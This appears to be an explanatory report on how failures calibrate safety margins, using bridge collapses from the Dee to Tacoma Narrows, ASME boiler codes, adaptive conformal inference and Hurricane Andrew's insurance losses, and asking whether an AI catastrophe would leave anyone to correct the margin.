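# How failures calibrate safety margins for unknown hazards, and whether AI catastrophe allows it

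## Margins for unknown hazards and how failures correct them

A margin is capacity, money or caution beyond what known hazards require. Engineers make beams stronger than the expected load, insurers hold more money than the expected claims, and regulators ask for more caution than the known dangers justify. Some of this margin covers familiar variation in things like wind, steel and house fires, and some covers hazards that nobody has thought of. Most bridges stand and most insurers pay their claims, even though it isn't obvious how anyone could work out the right margin for unknown hazards.

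One explanation is that people adjusted margins in response to losses. If a margin was too small, something broke or somebody went bankrupt, and those who remained raised it, while a long run without trouble tempted people to trim a margin that was too large. This report uses "failure feedback" to mean the process in which people learn from a loss that a margin is too small and revise it. After enough rounds, the margin may become calibrated, meaning that failures occur about as often as the people who set it intended. If this explanation is right, a similar allowance for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) may be hard to calibrate, because the worst of them might leave nobody to raise it.

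### Safety factors, reserves and loadings

The usual margin for a structure is a safety factor, the ratio of the load that engineers design it to survive to the largest load they expect it to meet. An engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, gives the example of a one-inch wire rope that can hold 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000, a factor of about 5.2. Factors for aircraft and spacecraft are much lower. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, US regulations require 1.5 for aircraft, and various spacecraft have used 1.4. With a factor of 1.5, a wing whose largest expected load is 100 tonnes has to survive 150.

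Insurers hold their margins in money. A reserve is what an insurer sets aside for losses it may have to pay. An insurer that expects £100 million of claims and sets aside £105 million has a margin of £5 million. A loading is the part of a premium above the expected loss, and it covers uncertainty, capital and expenses. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a £200,000 fire, the expected loss is £2,000 a year, so an annual premium of £2,600 includes a loading of £600.

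### Known variation and hazards nobody has listed

Dr. Drang explains why safety factors are above 1 using two curves, one for the loads a part might meet and one for the strengths it might have. Failures happen where the curves overlap. The wider the curves, the further apart the designer has to move them, and the larger the safety factor. Since the 1960s, structural engineers have tried to measure those widths and set factors to match. American standards multiply the load from people and furniture on a floor by 1.6, but the building's own weight by only 1.2, because engineers know the weight more accurately. An office floor with a design load of 50 pounds per square foot therefore has to carry 80. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* describes the same method for aerospace, using calibration studies of loads and strengths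 to set the factors.

All of that is known variation, but there is no curve for a failure mode the designer has missed. Dr. Drang's examples are the Tacoma Narrows bridge and the Liberty ships of the Second World War, whose steel failed by brittle fracture, which engineers did not yet understand. Spare strength may still help against a missed hazard if the hazard adds load or reduces strength. But the calculation has no term for that hazard, so an engineer who ties every factor to measured scatter could remove protection that nobody knew was there.

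Insurers account separately for unknown hazards. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, they must allow for events that their past data do not contain. Actuaries call these "events not in data" and call the allowance a loading, although it is added to reserves rather than premiums. In *ENID Loading*, Kirk and Krvavych (2016) recall that when Lloyd's, the London insurance market, was writing guidance on the new rules in 2009, Kirk thought that some allowance had to be included, that it surely could not be large, and that better methods would follow. The first indicative figures were 3–5% of reserves.

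To get such figures, the actuary assumes a probability distribution for claims, picks a cut-off for what is "realistically foreseeable" (say, anything that happens at least once in 20 years), and calculates the average claim with and without the part beyond the cut-off. The uplift is the ratio of the two averages. For one fairly volatile and skewed class of business, Kirk and Krvavych get 5.7%, or £5.7 million on a £100 million reserve.

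The uplift depends heavily on the cut-off. In the two actuaries' calculation for a typical reserve, a 3% uplift means the insurer can foresee only events that happen at least once in 12 years, and a 5% uplift means at least once in 8. An insurer that claims to foresee everything up to a 1-in-200-year event would add less than 0.75%. Beyond the cut-off, the calculation still extends a familiar curve, so it covers bigger versions of known losses better than new kinds of loss. The actuaries concede that the Lloyd's formulas do not really allow for the curve itself being wrong.

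Neither profession has a formula that derives the part of the margin for unlisted hazards from first principles. Practitioners point to experience instead. Dr. Drang writes that for most of history engineers chose safety factors by experience. Success sometimes persuaded them to reduce the factor, and they remembered failures. *Design philosophies* (2018), a TU Delft course transcript, gives a similar account of aircraft, in which designers first used judgement to make structures strong enough and later experience forced them to consider wear in service. Kirk and Krvavych say that most past trouble with reserves came from events not in the data, such as those at Lloyd's in the late 1980s and 1990s. These are practitioners' summaries, not measurements, but they suggest a simple mechanism by which experience shapes margins.

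### A rule that needs no theory of the hazard

Start with any margin. After each period with a failure, raise it by a. After each quiet period, lower it by b. Over N periods that include F failures, the total change in the margin is

aF − b(N − F).

Now suppose the margin settles, in the sense that it stays within some fixed range forever. Then this total cannot keep growing in either direction, so over a long time the raises and the cuts have to nearly cancel. Setting aF equal to b(N − F) and rearranging gives the long-run failure rate:

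F/N = b/(a + b).

If a safety factor rises by 0.20 after a failure and falls by 0.002 after each year without one, it takes a hundred such years to undo the increase from one failure. The failure rate therefore settles at about 1% a year (0.002/0.202).

This derivation does not depend on what the hazard is. The failures could come from wind, bad steel or a cause no engineer has identified, and the rate would still be about 1%, because it depends only on how much people raise the margin after a failure and how fast they lower it afterwards. The steps do not have to be equal, since the same formula holds with the average raise and the average cut. A profession that raises margins sharply after failures and lowers them slowly in effect chooses a low failure rate, even if it never sets an explicit target.

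The statisticians Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved a formal version. Their problem is forecasting. A model predicts a number, and a procedure called conformal inference puts a range around the prediction that should contain the true value some chosen share of the time, say 90%. The usual guarantee fails when the world changes. So they adjust the range as they go:

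α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the working setting at time t, err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α(t) by γ(1 − α), which widens the range, and a hit raises it by γα, which narrows the range. These amounts are a and b again, so b/(a + b) equals α.

They also bound the error. After T rounds, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

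(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT).

When the setting falls below 0, the range is infinitely wide and cannot miss, and when it rises above 1, the range is empty and cannot hit, so the setting never moves more than one step outside the interval from 0 to 1. Each surplus miss moves the setting by γ, so the number of surplus misses is bounded. This result requires no assumption about what generates the data, but it does require that a wide enough range always works. For a bridge, this means that some affordable amount of extra strength would have prevented the collapse.

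They tested the rule on the daily volatility of share prices, with a 90% target. They picked four stocks on which a fixed setting clearly failed, and on these the adaptive ranges stayed within chance variation of the target. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility went outside the fixed ranges during the 2008 crisis. But share prices are about the easiest possible setting for the rule, because every trading day gives a new result.

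Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, write the rule in terms of a threshold that rises after a miss and falls after a success, so it is easy to apply to the safety factor above. Suppose a factor of 3 always suffices and a factor of 1 never does. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.002, their bound keeps the number of failures within about 11 of 1% of the years. This is a weak guarantee over 1,000 years, when it allows 10 failures give or take 11, but it is proportionally tighter over 10,000 years, when it allows 100 give or take 11.

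They also show that with constant steps the threshold keeps moving after every result, so the true level of safety goes up and down even when nothing in the world changes. Even a perfectly set margin has lucky and unlucky runs, so holding the failure count very close to its target means reacting to luck. In engineering, this leads people to reduce a correct margin after a century that happened to have few failures. They prove that this overreaction is avoidable only if the permitted gap between the actual and the target rate shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds.

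And the rule counts failures without weighing them. A cracked girder and a collapse with hundreds of deaths each count as one.

### One failure in a million years

For some hazards, a failure rate of 1% a year is far too high. If the target is one failure in a million years, and each failure still raises the safety factor by 0.20, then each year without a failure must lower it by about 0.0000002. A century without failure would lower a safety factor of 2 to 1.99998.

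The error bound hardly changes, so the count may still be off by about 11 failures. But the target now allows only one failure per million years, so it takes about 11 million years for the guaranteed error in the failure rate to become as small as the target. The count can be off by this much because a factor that starts at 1 and should be near 3 needs about ten failures to get there, rising by 0.20 with each.

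A century without failure is also weak evidence that the margin is adequate. If the margin is right, the chance of such a century is 99.99%. If the margin is so weak that failures come a hundred times too often, the chance is still 99%.

How much failures can teach about rare faults depends on the number of trials, not the number of years. A million similar machines running for one year give a million machine-years of experience, so their owners can learn about very rare faults quite quickly. A single machine, or a single planet, gives only one year of experience per year, so learning about equally rare faults takes far longer.

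### Five conditions for failure feedback

Real losses can adjust a safety margin as the rule does in theory, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that failures happen often enough, relative to the failure rate people want, to adjust the margin before it is needed.

People also have to see the failures and trace them to the margin. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, note that methods like that of Gibbs and Candès typically assume that the true outcome is always observed. If half of all failures are recorded as years without failure, the rule steers the recorded rate to 1% but the true rate to about 2%. False alarms have the opposite effect, pushing the true rate below the recorded one. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove a bound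 in which much of the damage comes from the imbalance between hidden failures and false alarms. When they flipped reports at random in an image-labelling test, the margins became far too large, because successes outnumber failures and so most random errors are false alarms. Institutions with reputations to protect presumably hide failures more often than they report false ones, which would make their margins too small.

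Outcomes that are never observed are a further problem. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data (2026)* leaves the setting unchanged in rounds without an observed outcome, and shows that the data then only confine the failure rate to an interval. If inspectors see 60 of 100 structures and find one failure, the true rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 1% to 41%. Even when a collapse is observed, people have to believe that more margin would have prevented it before they will raise the margin, though they don't need to understand its cause. If they attribute the collapse to operator error, they may leave the margin unchanged.

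The people who set the margin must also survive the failure, because the formula for the next setting assumes a next round. The same firm need not survive. Dr. Drang calls the early collapses failures of the whole profession, and the profession learned from them. Competitors can also learn from an insurer's bankruptcy, but a loss that wipes out everyone who could learn from it leaves no one to correct the margin.

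For failures to correct a margin, the next system also has to resemble the last one. The theorem of Gibbs and Candès allows the world to change in any way, but it concerns a long-run average and covers only hazards that more of the same kind of margin can stop. If systems change faster than failures arrive, each correction fits a system that is no longer in use. Correcting in larger steps helps the margin keep up but makes it fluctuate more, and Gibbs and Candès find that the best step size grows with the speed of change.

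Lastly, somebody has to revise the margin. The formula does this automatically, but an institution needs a committee and a budget. People usually disagree about the revision, and those who would pay for a larger margin may win.

### Information and compulsion

A failure is evidence that the margin was too small, and it also compels action, because it brings claims, inquiries and lawsuits that are hard to ignore. The correction rule obscures the difference between these two effects because it uses a single signal both to measure the error and to move the margin.

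Evidence other than a failure can also show engineers how risky a design is. Suppose they think it equally likely that a design fails once in 100 years or once in 1,000. A failure this year is ten times likelier if the higher rate is right, so it should shift the odds from even to ten to one in favor of that rate. A good test could shift the odds just as far without hurting anyone, though it might not persuade anyone to spend money on a larger margin.

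People can learn from a real disaster and still do very little about it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls Covid a warning shot in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. It exposed weaknesses in public health agencies, but also showed that several vaccines could be ready within a year, when experts had expected at least two. People in biosecurity expected a burst of panic spending followed by neglect. According to Ord, even that burst did not happen, and spending to protect against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States.

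### An allowance that no loss could correct

Ord also made an unusually explicit allowance for unknown hazards. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance that various things would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia. MichaelA reports in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that Ord put unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 and, separately, "other" human-made risks that he could name, such as nanotechnology, at about 1 in 50. Ord's total for all risks is 1 in 6, so the unforeseen part adds roughly a quarter to everything he listed, compared with the insurers' first figure of 3–5%.

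The 1 in 30 figure is a probability, not a margin, but people could use it to decide how much caution to hold against unforeseen hazards. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 1 in 3,000 a year. Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90. MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly precise. The chance of a century without such a catastrophe is 90% at 1 in 10 and 99% at 1 in 90, so getting through the century would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the higher one. Some people might survive to see that the allowance had been too small, but by Ord's definition they could not use that evidence to recover.

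Ord's 2024 talk gives no new figure for unforeseen risks. It covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and he says none of those estimates has moved very far. He thinks the climate risk is lower than it was, partly because scientists narrowed the range of likely warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That correction didn't require a catastrophe because scientists could measure the climate, which they can't yet do for a hazard that nobody has identified.

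Estimates that no outcome has corrected can differ enormously. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts, but grants that concrete evidence may come too late. The objection seems fair, but governments still have to choose an allowance for unforeseen catastrophe. A government that plans for none has set its allowance at zero, and a catastrophe of this kind could not correct that figure either.

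## Bridges and boilers, whose margins fell after success and rose after collapse

When engineers explain how failures correct safety margins, they often use bridges as an example. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published *Structural accidents and their causes*, a study of 143 accidents. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, they noticed that about every 30 years, a weakness in a well-established type of bridge led to a major collapse.

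| Year | Bridge | Type | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed cast-iron girder | Girders twisted and buckled |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Bracing gave way in a gale |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compressed members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Deck twisted apart in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled |

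Sibly and Walker thought the designers had generally made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required. They blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", in which a factor that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in larger ones. For example, if a beam doubles in span but keeps the same cross-section and carries the same load at its middle, the bending stress doubles but the beam sags eight times as far. A designer who checks only the stress may not notice that the bridge has become too flexible.

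Success encourages designers to take such steps. In the book chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), the engineer Henry Petroski summarises the conditions Sibly found before the collapses: longer spans, more slender bridges, more confidence in analysis or smaller safety factors, usually several together. Only a smaller safety factor cuts the official margin, but the other changes can also reduce actual safety. After a collapse, engineers become cautious and often turn to a new type of bridge, which they design from first principles. As the new type succeeds, they grow used to it and forget why the first ones were so heavy.

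### The Dee, Tay and Quebec bridges

Robert Stephenson built the Dee Bridge for a railway at Chester in 1846. Its 98-foot spans were nearly 10 feet longer than any earlier ones of the type. Foundries could not cast a beam that long, so Stephenson bolted three castings together and added wrought-iron rods to make up for cast iron's weakness in tension. *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013) reports that the girders alone had a safety factor of about 1.5. Stephenson meant the rods to raise this to an acceptable level, but he could not calculate how much they would add.

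The rods helped far less than he expected. They went slack when the bridge sagged, and when they did pull tight they squeezed the top of the girder, where it had less iron. Part of the margin was therefore based on a wrong guess.

There were several warnings. Workers had to replace a cracked casting before the bridge was finished, and painters later measured sags of 3 to 5 inches under trains, though the foundry's tests had shown at most 2.5. But three linked trains had crossed safely in an opening test, and Petroski's American Scientist article *Past and Future Failures* (2004) quotes a historian's view that the government inspector had virtually admitted passing the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to work. On 24 May 1847 Stephenson had 18 tons of stone laid on the track to protect the timber from fire, and the added weight used up some of the bridge's margin against unknown hazards.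 Hours later a girder broke under a train and five people died.

Engineers responded quickly by propping up similar bridges, and later replaced them with stronger ones, according to the National Railway Museum. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the railway commissioners thought they knew enough about cast iron under steady pressure but not under heavy, fast trains. A royal commission then investigated and reported in 1849. Stephenson turned to other designs. INSDAG, an Indian steel institute, quotes him as saying that nothing taught young engineers as much as records of accidents.

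Even so, cast-iron bridges stayed in use for decades. In 1891, 44 years after the Dee collapse, one collapsed under a train at Norwood Junction, south of London. SREMG, a railway heritage group, reports that the inspector found a flaw in a girder but thought the bridge would have been too weak for the newer locomotives even without the flaw. Its safety factor had fallen because trains had become heavier. One railway company then had to rebuild eighty bridges.

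The Tay Bridge failed in a different way. The usual safety factor at the time was 4 to 5, according to *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*, but a safety factor multiplies whatever load the designer has calculated. Thomas Bouch assumed a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot, the lowest figure anyone had recommended to him, while French and American engineers used 40 to 50. At 10 pounds, he expected almost no force in the ties that braced the columns, according to the page *Wind Theory*. Multiplying such a small force by 4 gives little protection.

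In December 1879 a gale blew down the highest spans of the Tay Bridge and a train with 75 people on board. The court of inquiry blamed the bracing, but engineers still disagree about the wind. According to The Open University, Benjamin Baker, who later helped design the Forth Bridge, examined nearby structures and concluded that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot. If he was right, the pressure was at most 50% higher than the bridge's designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed, and poor workmanship and maintenance probably mattered more than his figure. Engineers built later truss bridges with more attention to detail and designed them for much stronger winds. The railway dropped Bouch's plan for a suspension bridge over the Forth and built a massive cantilever bridge instead.

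The Forth Bridge made cantilevers popular, and the Quebec Bridge was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, at 1,800 feet. Its designers cut the safety margin. The specifications allowed higher stresses than any established by past practice, and everyone involved accepted them without protest, according to the royal commission's findings in STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2*. The main compressed members, or chords, also had less bracing for their size than those of earlier bridges. The profession had no generally accepted formula for the strength of such members, according to the commission's report, published by the Government of Canada. No one tested them either, according to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse*.

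The bridge was also about 18% heavier than its designers had calculated, which raised the stresses by about 7%. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, accepted the increase. A safety factor is supposed to absorb errors like this, but Cooper had already used up much of it by allowing higher stresses. In August 1907 a chord buckled and the unfinished bridge fell, killing 75 workers. The commission thought the weight error alone would have condemned the finished bridge, even with stronger chords.

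Quebec is therefore the clearest case of a falling margin, and the worst fit for Sibly and Walker's claim that designers had met the accepted standard. The correction was also the most literal, since the Canadian government rebuilt the bridge with much heavier arms, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quebec Bridge Disaster*. The heavier arms did not protect the bridge from every hazard. In 1916 the new centre span fell while workers were lifting it into place, and 13 more people died. For the longest spans, engineers also switched from cantilevers to suspension bridges, where much of what they had learned about chords was less useful.

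### Roebling and Tacoma Narrows

Many early suspension bridges had blown down, and British engineers concluded that the type could not carry trains safely. The American engineer John Roebling studied the same failures to find out what a safe one would need. Petroski, in *Success Through Failure*, lists Roebling's answers: a heavy deck that the wind could not easily move, trusses to stiffen it, and diagonal cables, called stays, to steady it. Roebling used all three in a railway bridge across the Niagara Gorge in 1854, and the bridge survived.

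John Roebling also allowed for problems he could not foresee. By the usual account, he planned the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be six times as strong as their load required. He died in 1869, and his son Washington took over. In 1878 Washington found that a contractor had been supplying wire that inspectors had rejected. Much of it was already in the cables and could not be removed. He calculated that the cables were still several times as strong as necessary, and had the contractor add more good wire. John Roebling could hardly have included this fraud in his calculations, but the extra strength he had planned was enough to cover it.

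Wind was a different kind of hazard, and Roebling protected against it mostly with the deck, trusses and stays. Later designers gradually removed these protections. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had no stays. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had no stiffening truss, although its span was almost double the previous record, but its weight kept it still. In the late 1930s designers gave up the weight too. By then wind failures seemed so remote that, in Sibly and Walker's view, designers probably did not think about them. Roebling's precautions had worked so well that designers had seen few failures that showed why the precautions were needed.

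Leon Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1940. According to Brady, its span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. Other new suspension bridges were already moving in the wind, but engineers disagreed about the cause and the remedy, and apparently nobody feared a collapse. Four months after Tacoma Narrows opened, a 42-mile-per-hour wind set its deck twisting, and it fell within hours.

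The investigators found that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice. A larger safety factor against static load, such as the weight of the deck and traffic, would not have addressed the problem, because stronger cables do not stop a deck from twisting further and further. A lighter deck can even raise the official margin. Suppose the cables can hold 300 units and the bridge and its traffic weigh 100, a factor of 3. Cutting the weight to 60 with the same cables raises the factor to 5, but the wind can now move the deck more easily.

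After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers had to add a new calculation as well as more material. The collapse prompted research on how wind moves long, slender structures, and engineers rebuilt the bridge with stiffening trusses. Raising a margin after a failure works only when more of the same margin would have prevented that failure. More stiffness and weight would have prevented the Tacoma collapse, but more strength, which engineers had been watching, would not have.

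### Testing the 30-year pattern

The collapses came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. They are a handful of 143 cases, chosen because they fit a story about established designs, and Sibly and Walker offered the regular timing more as a point for discussion than as a serious finding. Many bridges fail for more ordinary reasons. *Analysis of Events in Recent Structural Failures* covers nearly 150 collapses and cases of serious damage, more than a third of them in bridges. Its main examples of outside causes of bridge failure are sideways impacts and other unexpected loads.

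Sibly and Walker speculated that 30 years is long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. This could explain why engineers forget, but it doesn't explain the regular timing of the collapses. Engineers retire every year, not all at once every 30 years, and different countries and types of bridge have no obvious reason to share a schedule.

In 1993 Petroski extended the pattern to about 2000 and picked the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running directly to towers, as the type most likely to fail. *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, a Geophysical Institute article from the time, reported his prediction that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically somewhere in the world. The cables of several such bridges did shake in the wind, but engineers fitted dampers, and by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically.

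Two new footbridges swayed under pedestrians and had to close. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, even though 150 people had danced on it as a test. London's Millennium Bridge closed after three days in June 2000 and reopened in 2002. Designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not the small sideways push. Once the bridges began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse.

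Petroski counted these closures as the failure due around 2000. They fit Sibly and Walker's mechanism very well, since a minor effect became decisive in a familiar type of bridge, but fit his forecast much less well, since he had named another type and neither bridge collapsed. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis did collapse in 2007, Petroski said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later excluded it because undersized plates at the joints had caused the collapse, rather than a new type of behaviour. The forecast puts the next failure around 2030, but it is very hard to prove wrong if a wobble counts as a failure and a collapse seven years late might count too.

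Engineers changed their designs after each of these collapses, and at Quebec and Tacoma they put back strength or stiffness that designers had removed. This is better evidence of failure feedback than the 30-year interval, which failure feedback doesn't require. It's harder to say whether the resulting margins were calibrated without knowing what failure rate engineers were aiming for in large bridges. In *Patterns of Failure* (2006), Petroski reports that some engineers wouldn't want to eliminate structural failures entirely, because a profession with no failures would be wasting material. That is a reason to accept some failures, but it doesn't specify a rate.

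### Boilers, where engineers lowered the factor on purpose

Steam boilers gave engineers far more failures to learn from. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites an insurer's records of 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year, and either figure means that a boiler exploded about every two days.

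For a long time, boiler explosions did not lead to a common set of design rules. A history published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) suggests this was partly because most explosions received little attention outside the places where they happened. An insurance company founded in 1866, the year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,500 people, did inspect boilers and set standards for them, and ASME issued a code for testing boilers in 1884. But Design World dates the public outcry to March 1905, when a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Inspectors had checked the outside of that boiler a month earlier, according to the New England Historical Society. ASME began work on a general code in 1911 and published it in 1915. Engineers had known for decades that boilers exploded, so the Brockton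 explosion probably did more to increase public demand for a code than to teach engineers about the danger.

The code's main safety margin is its design factor, the ratio of the stress at which the steel breaks to the maximum stress designers may use. Over the next century, ASME lowered this factor from 5 to 4 and then to 3.5. For steel that breaks at 70,000 pounds per square inch, that raised the permitted stress from 14,000 to 17,500 and then to 20,000. A vessel that needed a one-inch wall at a factor of 5 needs about 0.8 inches at 4 and 0.7 at 3.5. Even 3.5 is more than twice the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft.

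The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) dates the last cut to the 1999 addenda to the 1998 edition. The earlier dates are less certain because they come from a forum post. According to MIMFFS, in *1946 ASME Sect 8*, the factor fell to 4 in 1944, returned to 5, and fell to 4 for good in 1951. A reply repeats an old inspector's story that the wartime cut was meant to save steel and that owners were supposed to destroy the boilers built under it afterwards. If the story is true, neither explosions nor good service prompted the first cut.

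The later reasons were mostly technical. ASME's older rules set the wall thickness from the average stress around the vessel and relied on the safety factor and some design rules to cover higher stresses at particular spots. ASME's *Criteria of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (1969) explains that engineers could now calculate those local stresses instead of using "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge". From 1968, alternative rules let designers who did the detailed analysis use higher stresses. The Hendrix Group attributes the cut to 3.5 to better steel, welding and inspection, and better knowledge of how cracks spread. *ASME Section II Overview* (2020) adds that the cut brought the American code into line with comparable European ones, which suggests that competition may have mattered too.

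The vessels' good service record played a part in lowering the factor, but it's hard to say how large a part. The Boiler Code Committee wrote in the 1943 edition that it considered "the evidence of experience" alongside advances in design and materials. ASME probably wouldn't have cut the factor again in 1999, from 4 to 3.5, if vessels built with a factor of 4 had kept exploding. But decades of safe service at 4 didn't show that 3.5 would be safe. To go lower, the committee needed some reason to think the uncertainties had shrunk, and better steel and inspection gave it one. The suspension bridge designers of the 1930s had no comparable reason to think the wind had become less dangerous.

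The old factor of 5 may also have covered hazards that nobody had listed. ASME's history calls the safety record of vessels built to its code outstanding, but it gives no explosion rates before and after each cut in the factor, so it can't show whether the cuts removed any of that protection.

At least one regulator refused to apply the lower factor of 3.5 to old equipment, which still had its original steel and welds. In 2007, the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed that engineers checking an existing vessel could not use a higher stress than the code had allowed when the vessel was built.

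## Hurricane Andrew and the insurers who accepted a better estimate only after the loss

Boiler engineers used their new method of calculating local stresses to justify a thinner margin. By the late 1980s American hurricane insurers had a better way to estimate losses, but it called for a much thicker margin, and most of them ignored it until Hurricane Andrew hit Florida on 24 August 1992. Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion, more than twice the maximum many of them had thought possible for any hurricane.

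### Why insurers believed in a $7 billion maximum

Before Andrew, few insurers knew how much property they had insured along the coast. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling company AIR in 1987, wrote in PropertyCasualty360 in 2016 that they estimated possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected. An insurer that charged too little for coastal houses would therefore also underestimate how much it could lose there. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, looked at insured values by state. In Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022), someone who worked with those figures recalls that county data "would be crazy granular back then". An underwriter might estimate a maximum loss by taking an arbitrary percentage of the insured value in an area, according to Business Insurance's *Hurricane Andrew impacted how industry models catastrophe risks*.

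For about two decades no major hurricane struck a heavily populated area, so nothing exposed the weakness of these methods. Meanwhile, the insured value of Florida's coastal property rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, according to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998). A storm that destroyed the same share of that property would have cost 2.6 times as much in 1993 as in 1980.

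Insurers could have taken Hurricane Hugo as a warning. It hit South Carolina in 1989 as a Category 4 storm, the second-highest category, and cost insurers about $4 billion. Clark recalls in Insurance & Technology's *Catastrophe Modelers Credit Hurricane Andrew with Jump-Starting Business* that insurers thought Charleston was big enough to represent future risks, and that "somehow people got in their mind that $7 billion was the maximum". But Hugo's strongest winds had missed Charleston and crossed a thinly populated stretch of coast to the north.

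It isn't clear where the $7 billion figure came from. It may have started as an example, since an industry study in the Insurance Research Council's *Research Publications* traced the effects of two hypothetical $7 billion hurricanes on the insurance system. Many weather experts also put the worst case below $10 billion, according to the rating agency A. M. Best, which Lecomte and Gahagan quote.

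Insurers could have estimated what Hugo would have cost in Miami. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992), Clark points out that Hugo and Andrew had nearly identical maximum winds and that the Miami area had nearly four times as many people as Charleston. Four times Hugo's $4 billion is $16 billion, very close to Andrew's cost. The match is partly luck, but even this crude estimate would have shown that $7 billion was not a safe maximum.

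### How a catastrophe model works

Clark had published a better method in 1986, in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*. She argued that past losses are a poor guide to future ones because catastrophes are rare and the property in their path keeps changing. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake cost $364 million, or about $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some researchers thought a repeat could cost over $30 billion.

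A catastrophe model therefore simulates storms and calculates the damage each would do to today's buildings. For each simulated year, Clark's model drew the number of hurricanes from a distribution fitted to the records for 1900–1985. It gave each storm a landfall point, central pressure, size, forward speed and direction, and used these to calculate the wind speed in each zip code. Damage functions from engineering studies converted wind speed into the share of a building's value that the storm would destroy, adjusted for the building's age and construction. Multiplying that share by the insured value gave the loss.

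Clark ran the model for 2,000 simulated years and ranked the annual losses to produce a loss curve, which shows how often losses exceed any given amount. She also smoothed the storm frequencies along the coast, so that the simulation could produce hurricanes even where none had been recorded. The model could therefore cover hurricanes that nobody had seen, but not unforeseen kinds of damage.

Her example is an imaginary insurer with $7.17 billion of insured property.

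| Annual hurricane loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average | $9.0 million |
| Exceeded once in 5 years | $10.0 million |
| Exceeded once in 10 years | $24.2 million |
| Exceeded once in 20 years | $44.8 million |
| Exceeded once in 100 years | $117.9 million |

The average annual loss is about 0.126% of the insured value, so a house insured for $100,000 should contribute $126 a year. Clark calls this a catastrophe loading because insurers add it to the premium for ordinary losses such as fires. But it covers only the expected loss, and an insurer that charged only this for catastrophes could go bankrupt if a big storm came early.

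The loading, which is the part of the premium above the expected loss, depends on the upper end of the curve. To survive a 1-in-100-year loss, this insurer needs about $109 million beyond its average annual loss. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds $8.7 million a year to the insurer's costs, or $121 for each $100,000 house. The hurricane part of the premium is then $247, and almost half of that is loading.

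Recent experience would be a poor substitute for the curve, because this insurer has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a 1-in-100-year loss and loses less than $10 million in four years out of five. Clark warned in the same paper that after enough years without a catastrophe, insurers may compete for business in risky areas until they charge nothing for catastrophe risk.

### The $13 billion estimate

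AIR had about 30 clients when Andrew struck. Its model already showed that a major hurricane hitting Miami could cost insurers more than $30 billion, but Clark says few people believed this. The doubters had some reason. Clark had conceded in 1986 that the whole loss curve could not be checked against actual losses and that the damage functions were hard to test. Reinsurers had also made money for decades with their old formulas.

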